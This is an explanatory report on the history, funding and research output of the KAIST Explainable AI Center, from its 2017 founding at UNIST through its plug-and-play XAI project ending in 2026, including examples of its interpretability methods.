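# The KAIST Explainable AI Center: founding at UNIST, state funding and move to KAIST

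## How a national AI project created the center at UNIST in 2017

The KAIST Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center (XAIC) is a university research center in South Korea. It works on explainable AI (XAI), methods that show people why an AI system produced a given output. The computer scientist Jaesik Choi directs it. The center opened on 25 September 2017 at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) to carry out a research project for the national government. Choi later took a post at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), which now hosts the center.

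### A diagnosis that a doctor can check

A hospital might use a neural network to look for dementia in brain scans. The network learns from thousands of scans labelled by doctors, adjusting a very large number of internal values until its outputs match the labels. It may become very accurate, but for a new patient it gives only a diagnosis and perhaps a probability. The doctor cannot tell whether the network responded to shrunken brain tissue or to a mark the scanner left on the image. Reading the internal values doesn't help, because no single value means anything to a human reader.

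An XAI method helps the doctor check the network's decision. *인공지능 시스템의 신뢰성 확보를 위한 설명가능 인공지능 기술 동향* (Kim, 2021), a Korean survey of the field, describes techniques that trace a decision back through the network's layers to the input. They produce a heat map that colours the parts of the scan that contributed most to the decision. The doctor has some reason to take the decision seriously if the coloured area is tissue that dementia is known to damage, but good reason to ignore it if the area is an empty corner of the image.

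Other techniques change the input slightly many times, record how the output changes, and fit a simpler model to the results, without looking inside the network. Another option is to use a model that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree, which is a branching list of yes-or-no questions. Such models are usually less accurate.

Kim separates the accuracy of a decision from the accuracy of its explanation, since a heat map can misrepresent how a network reached a correct diagnosis. In 2021 researchers had only begun to develop ways to measure how accurate explanations are. In the 1970s, long before neural networks of this size, specialists already had trouble understanding the conclusions of medical expert systems. The term "explainable AI" dates from a 2004 paper about computer-controlled soldiers in a military simulation.

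### Ministry, institute and lead institution

The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) funds the center's government projects, and an institute known as IITP manages the grants. In 2017, IITP stood for the Institute for Information & Communications Technology Promotion. Its English name later changed, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) acknowledges it as the Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation.

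Under such a grant, the lead institution holds the agreement and answers for the project, while participating institutions do parts of the work. In a 2026 call from Ulsan Technopark for research under an IITP agreement, for example, organisations that bid together must name one member as representative, state each member's role and share of the budget in the research plan, and submit all the paperwork through the representative. The 2017 rules may have differed in detail, but UNIST had a similar role as lead institution of the first project, and Choi was the researcher in charge.

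### From the 2016 strategy meeting to the opening

The center's funding goes back to March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, played the Go champion Lee Sedol and the match set off a wave of public interest in AI in South Korea. Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at the state institute that evaluates science spending, described the government's response in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of investment priorities. On 17 March the government published a strategy that promised a total of 1 trillion won for machine intelligence by 2020. On 10 August a national science and technology strategy meeting adopted an AI project planned at 768 billion won.

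AI was one of nine national strategic projects that came out of the August meeting. UNIST listed the other eight as virtual and augmented reality, self-driving cars, lightweight materials, smart cities, precision medicine, new drugs, carbon recycling, and fine dust. In September 2017, UNIST put the AI project's total cost at 170 billion won up to 2023, less than a quarter of the 768 billion won in the original plan. Neither Lee nor UNIST explains the difference, and the two totals may not cover the same things.

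The project had three aims: to build an AI platform, to secure next-generation AI technology, and to bring leading services into use. The center's work fell under the next-generation technology, in a sub-task on "next-generation learning and inference". (In English UNIST called it "Learning·Sequencing", which is a mistranslation.)

By Lee Dong-wook's count, the government spent 135.2 billion won on machine intelligence in 2016, but only 2.9 billion of that on machine learning, which the experts in his survey ranked as the most important of the core technologies. UNIST's grant was worth up to 15 billion won over four and a half years, or roughly 3.3 billion a year. One consortium therefore stood to receive more each year than the government had spent on all machine learning in 2016. This comparison depends on how Lee sorted projects, and some of the work on explanation might belong under his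 much larger category of knowledge and inference.

Lee also reported fierce competition among ministries and companies for the new money, with some applicants relabeling existing projects as AI. It is unclear how much competition UNIST faced. SAIL, Choi's laboratory, thanked the "grant reviewers for selecting and supporting our team", so reviewers did assess the bid, but neither the laboratory nor UNIST named a rival. The laboratory also said it hosted "one of" the next-generation AI centers, which implies that there were others. A research group at Seoul National University, for instance, ran SNU BI's *Video Turing Test (VTT)* on an IITP grant whose number also begins with 2017.

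The project officially began in July 2017, and the selection became public at the start of August. The laboratory's notice links to a news agency report of 2 August and a UNIST release of 3 August. R&D World's *UNIST Embarks on Developing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* reprinted an English version by the end of the month.

The center opened on 25 September in room 703 of UNIST's Engineering Building III. About thirty people attended the ceremony, including UNIST's president, Mooyoung Jung, officials from MSIT and IITP, and Ulsan's deputy mayor for economic affairs. UNIST presented the center that day as the body that would carry out the sub-task, rather than as an existing research center that had won a grant.

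### How much money, and for how long

UNIST announced the award twice, each time in Korean and in English, and the announcements do not agree.

| Announcement (2017) | Government money | Period | Partners besides UNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIST, Korean, August | some 15 billion won | up to five years ("2+3") | KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei's medical system, AItrics |
| UNIST, English, August | 15 billion won | up to five years | the same four |
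| UNIST, Korean, September | up to 15 billion won | July 2017 to December 2021 | four universities, one company |
| UNIST, English, September | 1.5 billion won | four years and six months, to December 2021 | four universities, one company |

The figure of 1.5 billion won is almost certainly a mistake. Korean counts large sums in units of 100 million, so the Korean text gives the amount as "150" units, or 15 billion won, and it is easy to lose a factor of ten when translating this into English. Korea Biomedical Review also reported about 15 billion won ($13.7 million), but it relied on UNIST's own account, so it adds little independent evidence.

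The size of the consortium also suggests that 1.5 billion won is too low. Over 54 months, it would give a lead institution and at least four partners about 330 million won a year to share. The figure could conceivably refer to the first instalment, since an even share of 15 billion won for the second half of 2017 would be about 1.7 billion. But UNIST gave the figure for the whole project and did not mention instalments.

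UNIST wrote "up to" 15 billion in September, so that figure was a maximum. The announcement came at the start of the project and cannot show how much the government eventually paid.

The five-year and 54-month figures probably differ because the project ran during five calendar years, 2017 to 2021, but for only half of the first. Korean research agreements often divide the work into stages that follow calendar years. A later MSIT-funded project at ETRI, a government laboratory, *자율성장형 복합인공지능 원천기술 연구* (2021), had stages of two years, three years and one year, each starting in January and ending in December, with a report at the end of the stage. If UNIST's "2+3" worked the same way, the first stage covered 2017 and 2018, with eighteen months of actual work, and the second ran from 2019 to 2021.

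It is unclear whether UNIST had to pass a review to get from the first stage to the second. The words "up to five years" suggest that the last three were not guaranteed, but UNIST mentioned no review, and Korean practice varied too much for the notation to settle the matter. Under one materials programme of the time, run by another agency with its own rules, the institutions that had carried out the first stage advertised for lead institutions for the later stages and evaluated the applicants, according to the Korea Evaluation Institute of Industrial Technology's *2017년도 핵심소재원천기술개발사업 2~3단계 추진 공고 안내* (2017).

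The city of Ulsan added 100 million won a year for four years, starting in 2018. The total of 400 million won is under 3% of the government's maximum, but UNIST said the pledge had helped it win the selection. It also said the city had worked with it since the project was being planned.

The city wanted the project to help local industry. Companies such as Hyundai Heavy Industries and SK Energy import raw materials, and better price forecasts would help them buy more cheaply. Forecasts that came with explanations could also serve the Northeast Asia Oil Hub, Ulsan's plan to become a center for storing and trading oil. Automated diagnosis would fit the city's programme for biomedical industry. This case rests mostly on better prediction, and explanation, which set the project apart, plays a fairly small part in it.

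### The partners and what they promised

The four partners were KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei University (through its Severance Hospital) and AItrics, an AI company. At UNIST, Choi had two colleagues on the project, Sung Ju Hwang from Choi's school of electrical and computer engineering and Byoung Ki Seo from the school of business administration.

UNIST did not publicly say what each partner would do. Judging by their fields, the teaching hospital was probably meant to provide medical records and doctors to judge the explanations, and the business professor was probably meant to do the financial work. Seong-Whan Lee of Korea University attended the opening and is the only person from a partner institution whom UNIST named in the caption of the official photograph.

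The number of universities is also uncertain. In August UNIST named three besides itself, and in September it counted four without naming any. A fourth may have joined in between, but it is equally plausible that someone counted UNIST twice or counted Severance Hospital separately from Yonsei. The September English text gives the same count as the Korean text, but it appears to be a shortened translation, so it is weak confirmation.

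In the project's first weeks, UNIST was consistent about what it planned the software to do. In medicine, it would analyse electronic records, brain images and other data from the patient's body to diagnose diseases such as pancreatic cancer and dementia, and show the doctor the reasons for each diagnosis. In finance, it would advise on buying natural resources and trading shares, with a report explaining each decision to buy or sell. Choi told UNIST that the software would learn how changes in the main causes relate to changes in their effects, and would imitate the way people explain things in words or pictures.

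### A mission statement from DARPA

The center's mission statement has an American source. In *Welcome to XAIC*, the greeting on the center's KAIST website, Choi sets the goal of creating "a suite of new or modified machine learning techniques" that produce explainable models. Combined with good explanation techniques, these models are meant to let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems.

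The same sentence appears near the top of DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that launched the US Department of Defense research agency's own programme. The two versions match for about forty words except for one, where DARPA has "end users" and the center's website has "and users", evidently a typing error. Choi's greeting does not credit DARPA. The greeting is on the KAIST site, so it does not prove that the center used this wording in 2017. The center could have done so, since DARPA posted its call on 10 August 2016, coincidentally the day of the Korean strategy meeting.

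According to XAITK, a website for software from the American programme, DARPA's work ran from 2017 to 2021, the same years as the center's first project. The Korean press reported $13.7 million in funding for UNIST's whole consortium, while Charles River Analytics, which led one of several DARPA teams, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million. The company's team centered its explanations on causality, and UNIST also promised to analyze cause and effect.

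The two plans shared a sentence but were meant for quite different users. UNIST planned for doctors and traders, while DARPA had military users in mind, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has flagged some activity for investigation, or an operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions.

DARPA's programme also included a contest. Several teams would spend eighteen months demonstrating their methods on problems they chose, then thirty months on common problems set by a government evaluator. A separate team would study the psychology of explanation to help establish what makes an explanation effective. In 2017, UNIST announced no common test problems, outside evaluator, or measure of whether explanations would improve doctors' decisions.

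## The move to KAIST and the end of the first project

Choi left UNIST in August 2019 and joined KAIST's Graduate School of Artificial Intelligence in September, according to Choi's web page. By then, the first project had run for 26 of its 54 months. KAIST had been a partner since 2017, so Choi moved from the lead institution to a participating one.

The center's name also moved to KAIST. In the 2020 slides *Conditions for Trustworthy AI*, Choi placed the center at KAIST's Graduate School of AI. A biography that KAIST (2024) published for a series of tutorials lists Choi as director of the KAIST center from 2019. Choi's *Curriculum Vitae* treats the center as a single one, listing one directorship at "KAIST/UNIST" since July 2017. None of these documents gives a date for the transfer of the grant, which is separate from the moves of Choi's job and the center's name.

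### How a grant can follow a professor

A Korean government grant belongs to an institution, so it does not automatically move with a professor who leaves. MSIT's rules for information-technology research, as of 13 February 2019, required the researcher in charge to belong to the lead institution. UNIST could have put someone else in charge or handed the lead to KAIST. It could also have kept both the project and Choi if KAIST had allowed Choi to hold a second post in Ulsan. Giving up the project without a good reason could have led to a three-year ban from state research and an order to repay up to the whole grant.

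To hand over the lead, UNIST had to apply to IITP in writing at least a month before that year's agreement ended. The application had to include a notarised contract between the old and new hosts and the consent of every participating institution. IITP had 15 days to answer or explain a delay, and the change took effect on the day of approval. The minister, rather than IITP, had to approve the change if the ministry had picked the institution without a competition or had signed the agreement itself. Reviewers had assessed UNIST's bid in 2017, which suggests a competition, so the decision was probably IITP's to make.

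Each institution kept its project funds in a separate account, and IITP had to approve any change to an institution's total budget. Institutions could carry unspent research money into the next year of the same project. Universities could keep unspent overhead, the part of a grant that covers general running costs, if they used it for permitted purposes. UNIST may therefore have kept some money even if the rest of the grant moved.

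Ownership of the equipment was harder to determine, because the article on ownership did not cover a change of lead. Equipment belonged to "the lead institution", apart from items that a partner had bought for itself under the research plan. UNIST and KAIST presumably had to settle in their contract who kept the computers. Inventions belonged to the institution that developed them, so patents from the first two years would normally have stayed with UNIST.

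Students did not move automatically with the project, because they were enrolled at their university. Institutions had to report changes in research staff to IITP within 30 days, but not changes among students paid from a central university fund. Ministry guidelines from August 2019 governed those funds.

### Did the grant move?

KAIST probably took over the project from UNIST. In the CV, Choi claims to have led it until December 2021, under a single award from IITP. Under the 2019 rules, this required either KAIST to become the lead institution or Choi to keep a second post at UNIST. The CV lists no UNIST post after August 2019, which makes a transfer more likely, although "KAIST/UNIST" would fit either arrangement. The CV does not give the grant number, which would help to show whether the same agreement continued.

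The date is a guess. If the project's years ended in December, as was common, UNIST had to apply by the end of November for a handover in 2019. The handover may also have happened later.

Choi puts the award at 15.4 billion won, which equals the government's maximum of 15 billion plus the 400 million that the city of Ulsan had pledged. The CV may include the city's money, but Choi attributes the whole sum to IITP, so the match may be a coincidence. Even if the city's money is included, the figure could be the planned total, so it would not prove that Ulsan kept paying in 2020 and 2021, after the project's leader had left the city.

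It is also unclear whether UNIST formally stayed in the consortium, but its students did much of the work. Twelve of the students listed in Choi's CV received UNIST degrees after the move, ending with a doctorate in February 2023. The first KAIST degree on the list dates from August 2021, so for almost two years every student who graduated under Choi did so from UNIST. Three of the four students who finished a master's degree at UNIST in August 2019 went on to doctoral study at KAIST.

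The professors also dispersed. Sung Ju Hwang, a member of UNIST's 2017 team, was at KAIST by October 2020. Byoung Ki Seo, the team's business professor, was still working with Choi in 2023, when they and others published a paper on finding the causes of companies' results in financial reports. One co-author had written a UNIST master's thesis on a similar subject in 2020, so part of the financial research promised in 2017 continued.

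### What UNIST built next

In 2020 UNIST won a place in MSIT's programme for AI graduate schools, worth up to 19 billion won over ten years. Ulsan promised another 2.7 billion won by 2024, almost seven times its pledge to the XAI project. The city was evidently still interested in AI, but it was now paying for a whole school, which would be harder for one professor to move to another university.

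UNIST's announcement did not mention the XAI center, but one of the new school's three main research problems, "trustworthy AI", overlapped somewhat with the center's subject. The other two were efficient AI and general-purpose AI. The school also planned an "AI Innovation Park" to help manufacturers in Ulsan and the surrounding region. Sam H. Noh, the professor in charge, and Choi were co-authors of a 2020 paper about training large networks, another sign that the two sides remained on working terms.

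### The new host and the company downstairs

KAIST's main campus is in Daejeon, but Choi lists Seongnam, a city just south of Seoul, as the main office. Choi has directed the Graduate School of AI's research center in Seongnam since January 2020. That center, on the 18th floor of an office building in the Bundang district, co-hosted the XAI center's tutorials in 2024. The XAI center had thus moved from Ulsan, an industrial city on the south-east coast, to the edge of Seoul.

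The school is now named after the businessman Kim Jaechul. Choi used only "Graduate School of Artificial Intelligence" in slides from 2020, but used the longer name in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Connect AI and Human*, a 2022 presentation. The school therefore seems to have changed its name between the two talks.

INEEJI, an AI company that Choi founded in January 2019 while at UNIST and still runs, has its address in Room 316 of the same building. Its director of engineering, Boseon Yoo, was a postdoctoral researcher under Choi at UNIST and KAIST from December 2017 to August 2021, during most of the first project. INEEJI raised 5.5 billion won from investors in May 2022 and 11.1 billion in December 2023, which together slightly exceed the project's total grant.

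Professors may start companies, and the government wanted its research to reach industry. But with one person in charge of both the center and the company, it is hard for an outsider to tell the center's work from the company's. The 2022 slides in which Choi presented the state project's results carry the names of both KAIST and INEEJI. Under the 2019 rules, a company needed a contract with a university to use an invention the university owned. Choi mentions no such contract with INEEJI in the CV or the slides.

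### Counting the results

The 2022 slides include totals for the whole project. Readers can partly check these totals against the CV, which lists Choi's own work from 2017 to 2021.

| Output | Whole project (2022 slides) | Choi's own (CV) |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 87, at "top" conferences | 16 |
| Journal papers | 45, in "top" journals | 8 |
| Open-source projects | 44 | none listed |
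| Patents | 37, of which 2 registered | 1 US patent, 1 US application |
| Industrial projects | 11 | 11 company contracts |

The consortium included several universities and a company, so the gap in the number of papers is not suspicious in itself. But at least 71 of the conference papers must have come from other members, and Choi's slides don't list the titles, so the papers can't be checked. The slides also don't specify which conferences count as "top" or how closely a paper had to relate to the project. Choi's own publications from those years include one on a biological sensor for watching cells recycle their parts, which has little to do with explaining AI. If the total includes papers like that, it overstates the amount of research on explaining AI.

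The other totals have similar limits. The team released 44 open-source projects, but the total doesn't measure whether anyone used them. Only two of the 37 patents were registered, which may just be because most of the applications were recent and patent offices often take years to decide.

Eleven of the company contracts in Choi's CV began between July 2017 and December 2021, so these are probably the eleven industrial projects on the slides. The CV gives amounts for ten of them, which total about 2.3 billion won, equivalent to 15% of the government's award.

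However, only five of the eleven contracts have titles that mention explanation, and all five began after the move to KAIST. The earliest, signed with KEB Hana Bank in December 2019, was to show why a model predicted that a business would fall behind on its loan. Contracts with Samsung Electronics, the steelmaker POSCO and the internet company NAVER followed in 2021. The two contracts from the UNIST years were for diagnosing faults in coal-fired boilers and for a "smart" blast furnace. Companies seem to have paid Choi for prediction before they paid for explanation.

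The applications had also changed since UNIST promised diagnoses and trading advice in 2017. The examples on the 2022 slides are monitoring patients in intensive care, credit rating, steelmaking, semiconductors and image generation. This makes it difficult to judge the project by its original promises, although some change is normal over almost five years and the new examples may well be more useful.

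The larger problem is that none of the totals measures whether the explanations helped anyone. According to a diagram on the slides, some partners were to obtain medical and financial data and evaluate "usability", a task UNIST had not announced in 2017. But Choi's summary of results includes no findings from such evaluations.

An official assessment would be better evidence. Under the 2019 rules, the lead institution had to submit a final report within 45 days of a project's end. IITP then graded the work as excellent, ordinary or failed, and normally had to publish the report. Choi's slides do not include a grade.

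### Keeping the explanation when a network shrinks

One study on the slides illustrates the group's aim. A trained neural network is often too big for the computer in a car or a wearable health monitor, so engineers compress it. For example, they remove the parts that contribute least to its output, then train the rest a little more. They normally consider the compression a success if the small network gives nearly the same answers as the large one.

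Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, showed that compression can distort a network's heat maps even when it preserves the decisions, which this test does not detect. For example, a compressed network might still recognise a pedestrian while its heat map no longer highlights the pedestrian. An engineer who relied on the map to investigate an accident could draw the wrong conclusion.

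The cause is that ordinary compression methods try to preserve only the network's predictions. The remedy is to preserve the heat maps as well:

1. The original network and the smaller one process the same image, and the method produces a heat map for each.
2. The method measures how far the two maps differ.
3. It adds this difference, as a penalty, to the usual penalty for wrong answers.
4. Training adjusts the smaller network to reduce both penalties together.

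Park and colleagues reported that this worked with several kinds of compression. Choi's slides show a pair of pictures at a compression rate of 50%, in which the new method keeps the explanation and an older method loses it. Two pictures are weak evidence, but the paper also included numerical tests.

The method makes the small network's heat maps match the large network's, including any errors. It is still useful because engineers who have checked a large network's explanations would otherwise have to check the small network's from scratch.

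Choi was not an author of this paper. All four authors were at KAIST, and two of them, including Hwang, were also at AItrics, the company in the original consortium. The paper is therefore a plausible example of the many papers counted in the project's total but missing from Choi's CV. Choi later worked on the same problem. In October 2023 Hyundai Motor began funding a year of research, worth 85 million won, on keeping AI models explainable while compressing them.

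## The second project, 2022 to 2026

The center won its second government grant in 2022. According to KAIST, MSIT selected it to host "Development of Plug and Play Explainable Artificial Intelligence Platform", a 13 billion won project running from April 2022 to December 2026. This time the center was already established, and KAIST was the host from the start.

In the first project, researchers tried to build explanation into a model while designing it. The "plug and play" project is for existing models whose developers never planned for explanation, such as a credit-scoring system that a bank has used for years.

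### A 45 billion won plan

Government ministries had outlined the project in May 2021 in a strategy for trustworthy AI, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략*. Public trust in AI was low. In a poll of 456 citizens, only 55 said they would let an AI make an important personal decision for them. A Korean company had also just withdrawn its chatbot Iruda, about a month after launch, over hateful remarks about sexual minorities and possible breaches of privacy. The ministries wanted companies to tell users when a service relied on high-risk AI, and they promised to study a right to an explanation over the longer term. Such a right would create demand for a tool that adds explanations to existing systems.

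The new explanations were also meant to reach more people. The ministries said the first project explained decisions at a level suited to developers, while the second would adapt its explanations to the user, in written reports or conversation. Their example was an AI insurance adjuster that divides the blame for an accident and explains its reasons in a report.

The ministries planned to spend 45 billion won on this work from 2022 to 2026. Choi's 2025 slides, *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the same figure for the South Korean government's investment in XAI. KAIST's 13 billion won is 29% of that total. The 45 billion covers explanation alone, since the strategy budgeted a separate 20 billion for fairness research and had not yet set an amount for protecting AI from attacks.

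It is unclear what accounts for the other 32 billion won. The 45 billion had passed a preliminary feasibility study, an early stage in Korean budgeting, so the government may have spent less. It may also have funded other XAI projects, or the partner universities may have received money on top of KAIST's 13 billion. Choi's figure matches the 2021 plan exactly, so it probably comes from the plan rather than a record of spending.

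The center's own grant fell from a maximum of 15 billion won over 54 months to 13 billion over 57 months. That is 18% less per month, about 228 million won instead of 278 million. Over the same period, the government planned to spend 2.4 times as much on XAI as before, based on the strategy's figure of 18.47 billion won for the first project. Another table in the strategy gives 18.7 billion, but the lower figure is probably correct, because it adds up with the other projects in its table to the stated total of 29.5 billion. The strategy doesn't explain why its figure for the first project is about 3 billion won higher than the one in Choi's CV.

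The center also had a three-month gap between the projects, from January to March 2022, and neither Choi nor KAIST explains how it paid its costs during that time. Contracts that Choi signed with Samsung Electronics, POSCO and NAVER in 2021 may have paid some of them, and KAIST may have used overhead left from the first project.

### Who stayed and who joined

OpenXAIProject's *PnPXAI*, the download page for the project's main software, lists Seoul National University, Korea University, Sogang University and the state laboratory ETRI as institutions that worked with KAIST. The list begins with "including", so there may be other partners. The page credits IITP grant RS-2022-II220984.

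KAIST and Korea University are the only members of the founding consortium on this list, which does not include UNIST, Yonsei University or AItrics. Seong-Whan Lee, the Korea University professor who attended the 2017 opening, still publishes on explanation, and KAIST lists a paper by Lee and two colleagues among the center's publications.

The download page describes two of the partners' tasks. Bohyung Han of Seoul National University leads Research Task 2, whose team worked with the KAIST team on explaining diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease. Myoung-Wan Koo of Sogang University leads Research Task 3, whose team did the same for dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles. KAIST presumably leads Task 1. The roles of Korea University and ETRI are unclear.

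The Alzheimer's work continues UNIST's 2017 plan for dementia. It uses counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the network to give a different result. For a brain scan, the explanation could be a picture of the same brain, altered so that the network would classify it as healthy.

The known partners include no hospital, although one of the center's founding partners was a teaching hospital. In a project that KAIST lists separately from the center, Choi's laboratory is working with a hospital that Choi calls SNUBH, the usual abbreviation for Seoul National University Bundang Hospital. They are developing a system that predicts whether a patient will suffer acute kidney injury within 48 hours. It uses blood tests, vital signs, prescriptions and surgical records, and shows doctors the risk factors they can change. This is close to what UNIST promised in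 2017, but the center's grant may not be paying for it.

### How PnPXAI explains a picture of a goldfish

The project's main product is PnPXAI, a free software package. Choi presents it as an attempt to let non-experts use XAI easily. One example on the slides is a network that has labelled a photograph "goldfish". The package handles it in five steps:

1. The detector identifies the structure of the network, which the user must have built in PyTorch, a widely used programming library.
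2. The recommender selects the explanation methods that suit this structure, the type of data and the task.
3. Each selected method produces its own explanation, such as a heat map.
4. The evaluator scores the explanations and ranks them according to the qualities that matter most to the user. In Choi's example, the winner scores 0.8.
5. The optimizer adjusts a method's settings, such as how many altered copies of the photograph it makes, and keeps the combination with the best score. It normally tries 50 combinations.

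The evaluator measures a heat map's correctness, continuity and compactness. A map is correct if it reflects what the network used. One test of correctness hides the parts of the photograph that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how quickly the network's confidence in "goldfish" falls. It then starts again with the lowest-ranked parts. If the map is correct, confidence should fall much faster the first time, and the score is the area between the two confidence curves. Continuity means that similar photographs get similar maps, and compactness means that a map highlights only a small part of the photograph.

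Automatic scoring is progress, but the software calculates all three scores without user feedback on whether the explanation helped, so a heat map could come first in PnPXAI's ranking and still be useless to a doctor. Choi's slides also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues that lists twelve qualities of a good explanation, several of which depend on the person reading it.

KAIST's claim that the package simplifies explanation "without requiring expert knowledge" is true only for people who can program. Users have to write short functions that extract the inputs and labels from their data, and the sample code on the download page calls one such function without defining it. The sample also sets the optimizer to maximise a score, next to a comment that reads "less is better". Someone who copied it without knowing the metric might end up with the worst settings. These are small faults in an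 early version (0.1.4), but a beginner would find them hard to spot.

The package's licence, Apache 2.0, lets companies use and change the software without paying. A bank could therefore benefit from the state's investment without signing a contract with KAIST.

### Companies and the state pay for the same research

KakaoBank, a South Korean bank, did sign one. KAIST and the bank worked on making explanations faster, and KAIST described the results in a press release, *KAIST-KakaoBank Speeds Up 'Explainable AI' by 11 Times* (AlphaGalileo, 2025).

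Suppose a model rejects a loan and the bank wants to know how much the applicant's income mattered. A common approach is to replace the income with reference values, called baselines, and see how the model's output changes. An accurate answer can take hundreds or thousands of baselines, which is too slow when a customer is waiting.

The researchers found that many baselines give largely redundant information. Their method, ABSQR, uses matrix algebra to pick a few baselines from which it can approximate the results of the rest. It also groups similar cases and reuses precalculated weights, so it does not have to run the model repeatedly for each new customer.

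ABSQR was 8.5 times faster on average than a method that used every baseline, and just over 11 times faster at best, which is the figure in the headline. The researchers also reported that ABSQR kept "up to 93.5%" of the slower method's accuracy, but the release gives no average. The tests used standard datasets, so they don't show how well the method works on the bank's own customers.

According to the release, KakaoBank funded the study through a research project on XAI in finance, and the state funded it through the MSIT project on plug-and-play explanation. The release doesn't include the amount from each. Six of the nine authors were at KAIST and three at the bank. Three of the KAIST authors, including Choi, also wrote the paper on PnPXAI.

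Hyundai may have supported similar work. KAIST says a past project for the company found limitations in Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit for a decision among its inputs, and proposed a new rule. The description closely matches a 2025 paper by Wonjoon Chang, Myeongjin Lee and Choi, which Choi summarises in the slides.

The problem arises when two inputs give the same information. For example, a network might recognise a dog from either ear, so that its score is 0 with no ears visible and 1 with one or both. The interaction between the ears is the score for both, minus the score for each one alone, plus the score for neither, which is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The Shapley value of an ear is its score alone plus half of this interaction, or ½, so each ear gets only half the credit although either would have been enough.

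The new rule counts negative interactions as zero, so each ear gets a full 1. In the tests Choi reports, people would need far fewer of the top-ranked inputs to recover the original decision, which makes the explanation shorter. But the credits no longer add up to the network's score (in this example they total 2 instead of 1), so a reader can't treat them as shares of the decision.

### The 2025 totals

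Choi's 2025 slides list results for both projects.

| Output | First project | Second project, as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at top conferences | 87 | 106 |
| Papers in top journals | 45 | 54 |
| Patents | 37, of which 2 registered | 51 applications |
| Software | 44 open-source projects | 57 releases |
| Tutorials | 31 online | 12 tutorials and briefings |

The two columns probably cover separate results. If the later totals included the first project's results, the second project would have added only 19 conference papers, 9 journal papers and 14 patents in more than three years. The second column also lists fewer tutorials, which could hardly happen in a running total unless Choi changed how they were counted. On the center's website, KAIST advertises more than 183 publications, next to papers whose latest dates are from 2023. That is already more than the 160 papers on the 2025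 slides, although the website may count publications that the slides leave out.

If so, the researchers published faster than before. Even if the slides date from the end of 2025, 160 papers in 45 months is about 3.6 a month, compared with 2.4 in the first project. The cost per paper depends on which budget paid for them. If the 13 billion won covered all the papers and KAIST spent it evenly, each cost about 64 million won, down from 114 million in the first project. If the full 45 billion paid for them, each cost about 222 million, nearly twice as much as before.

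Choi now defines "top" journals as those with an impact factor of at least 4.0, which means that their recent articles receive about four or more citations a year on average. It is still unclear how closely a paper had to relate to explanation. The publications on the center's website include one on estimating human poses in three dimensions and another on giving investment advice without exposing private data, neither of which is obviously about XAI.

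### A standard from 2020

Choi lists having "led the world's first international standard for XAI" among the achievements on the 2025 slides. The document is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification (TS) on the objectives and methods of explaining machine-learning models. International standards bodies use technical specifications when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard.

On another slide, Choi names Jaeho Lee as the participant and dates the proposal to 16 November 2020, more than sixteen months before the second project began. In the 2022 slides, Choi had already described the standard as "initiated" from Korea. The proposal is therefore better credited to the first project than to the second. Members of the center may have helped draft the text after 2022, and one of Choi's doctoral students works on standards for XAI, but Choi doesn't list any specific contributions.

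### Tutorials and the next grant

The center also teaches people outside the project. In June 2024 it held its second annual workshop at a computing conference on Jeju Island. KAIST's *KCC 2024 '설명가능 인공지능(XAI) 워크샵' 논문 모집* (2024) announced the workshop and its prizes for the best papers. A Yonsei professor spoke there about XAI in digital health, so Yonsei still had some contact with the center.

In December 2025 the center ran a five-day series of eleven talks, in Seongnam and online. Ten speakers came from KAIST and one from NAVER, with none from the four partner institutions. Four talks dealt with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts inside a model that cause its behaviour. KAIST highlighted this work on large language models in its invitation, a shift from the heat maps of the center's early years.

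In that series, the doctoral student Won Jo presented a way to trace a model's decision through its internal paths. A year later, KAIST announced results on the same subject, which Koo Bon-hyuk (2026) reported on 8 December in *“AI는 왜 엉뚱한 답을 할까”…KAIST, ‘판단 경로’ 찾았다*. Tracing these paths is difficult because when researchers block one, another often takes over, which makes the first look unimportant. The new method, causal path tracing, works backwards from the answer. It tests whether changing a set of paths changes the decision and whether those paths alone can reproduce it.

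On average, the selected paths alone reproduced 98.1% of the decisions of language models and 96.4% of those of image models. These figures measure agreement with the original model, including its mistakes. In image models, the team also found paths for recognising dogs, birds, clothes and vehicles, and switching them off selectively reduced accuracy on those subjects. Koo said the method still needs testing on larger and more complex models.

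Koo's article doesn't name a funder. The second project may well have paid for some of the research, since Jo presented it during the grant period.

The grant ends this month, and there is no public sign of a renewal. KAIST lists several other projects at Choi's laboratory, including an AI assistant for weather forecasters and a search for faults inside neural networks. The closest to a successor is AI Guardians, which aims to make AI robust, controllable and unbiased, but it is not mainly about explanation. KAIST does not give its budget or dates. After the first project ended, the center waited three months for its next grant, so a similar gap in early 2027 would not be unusual.
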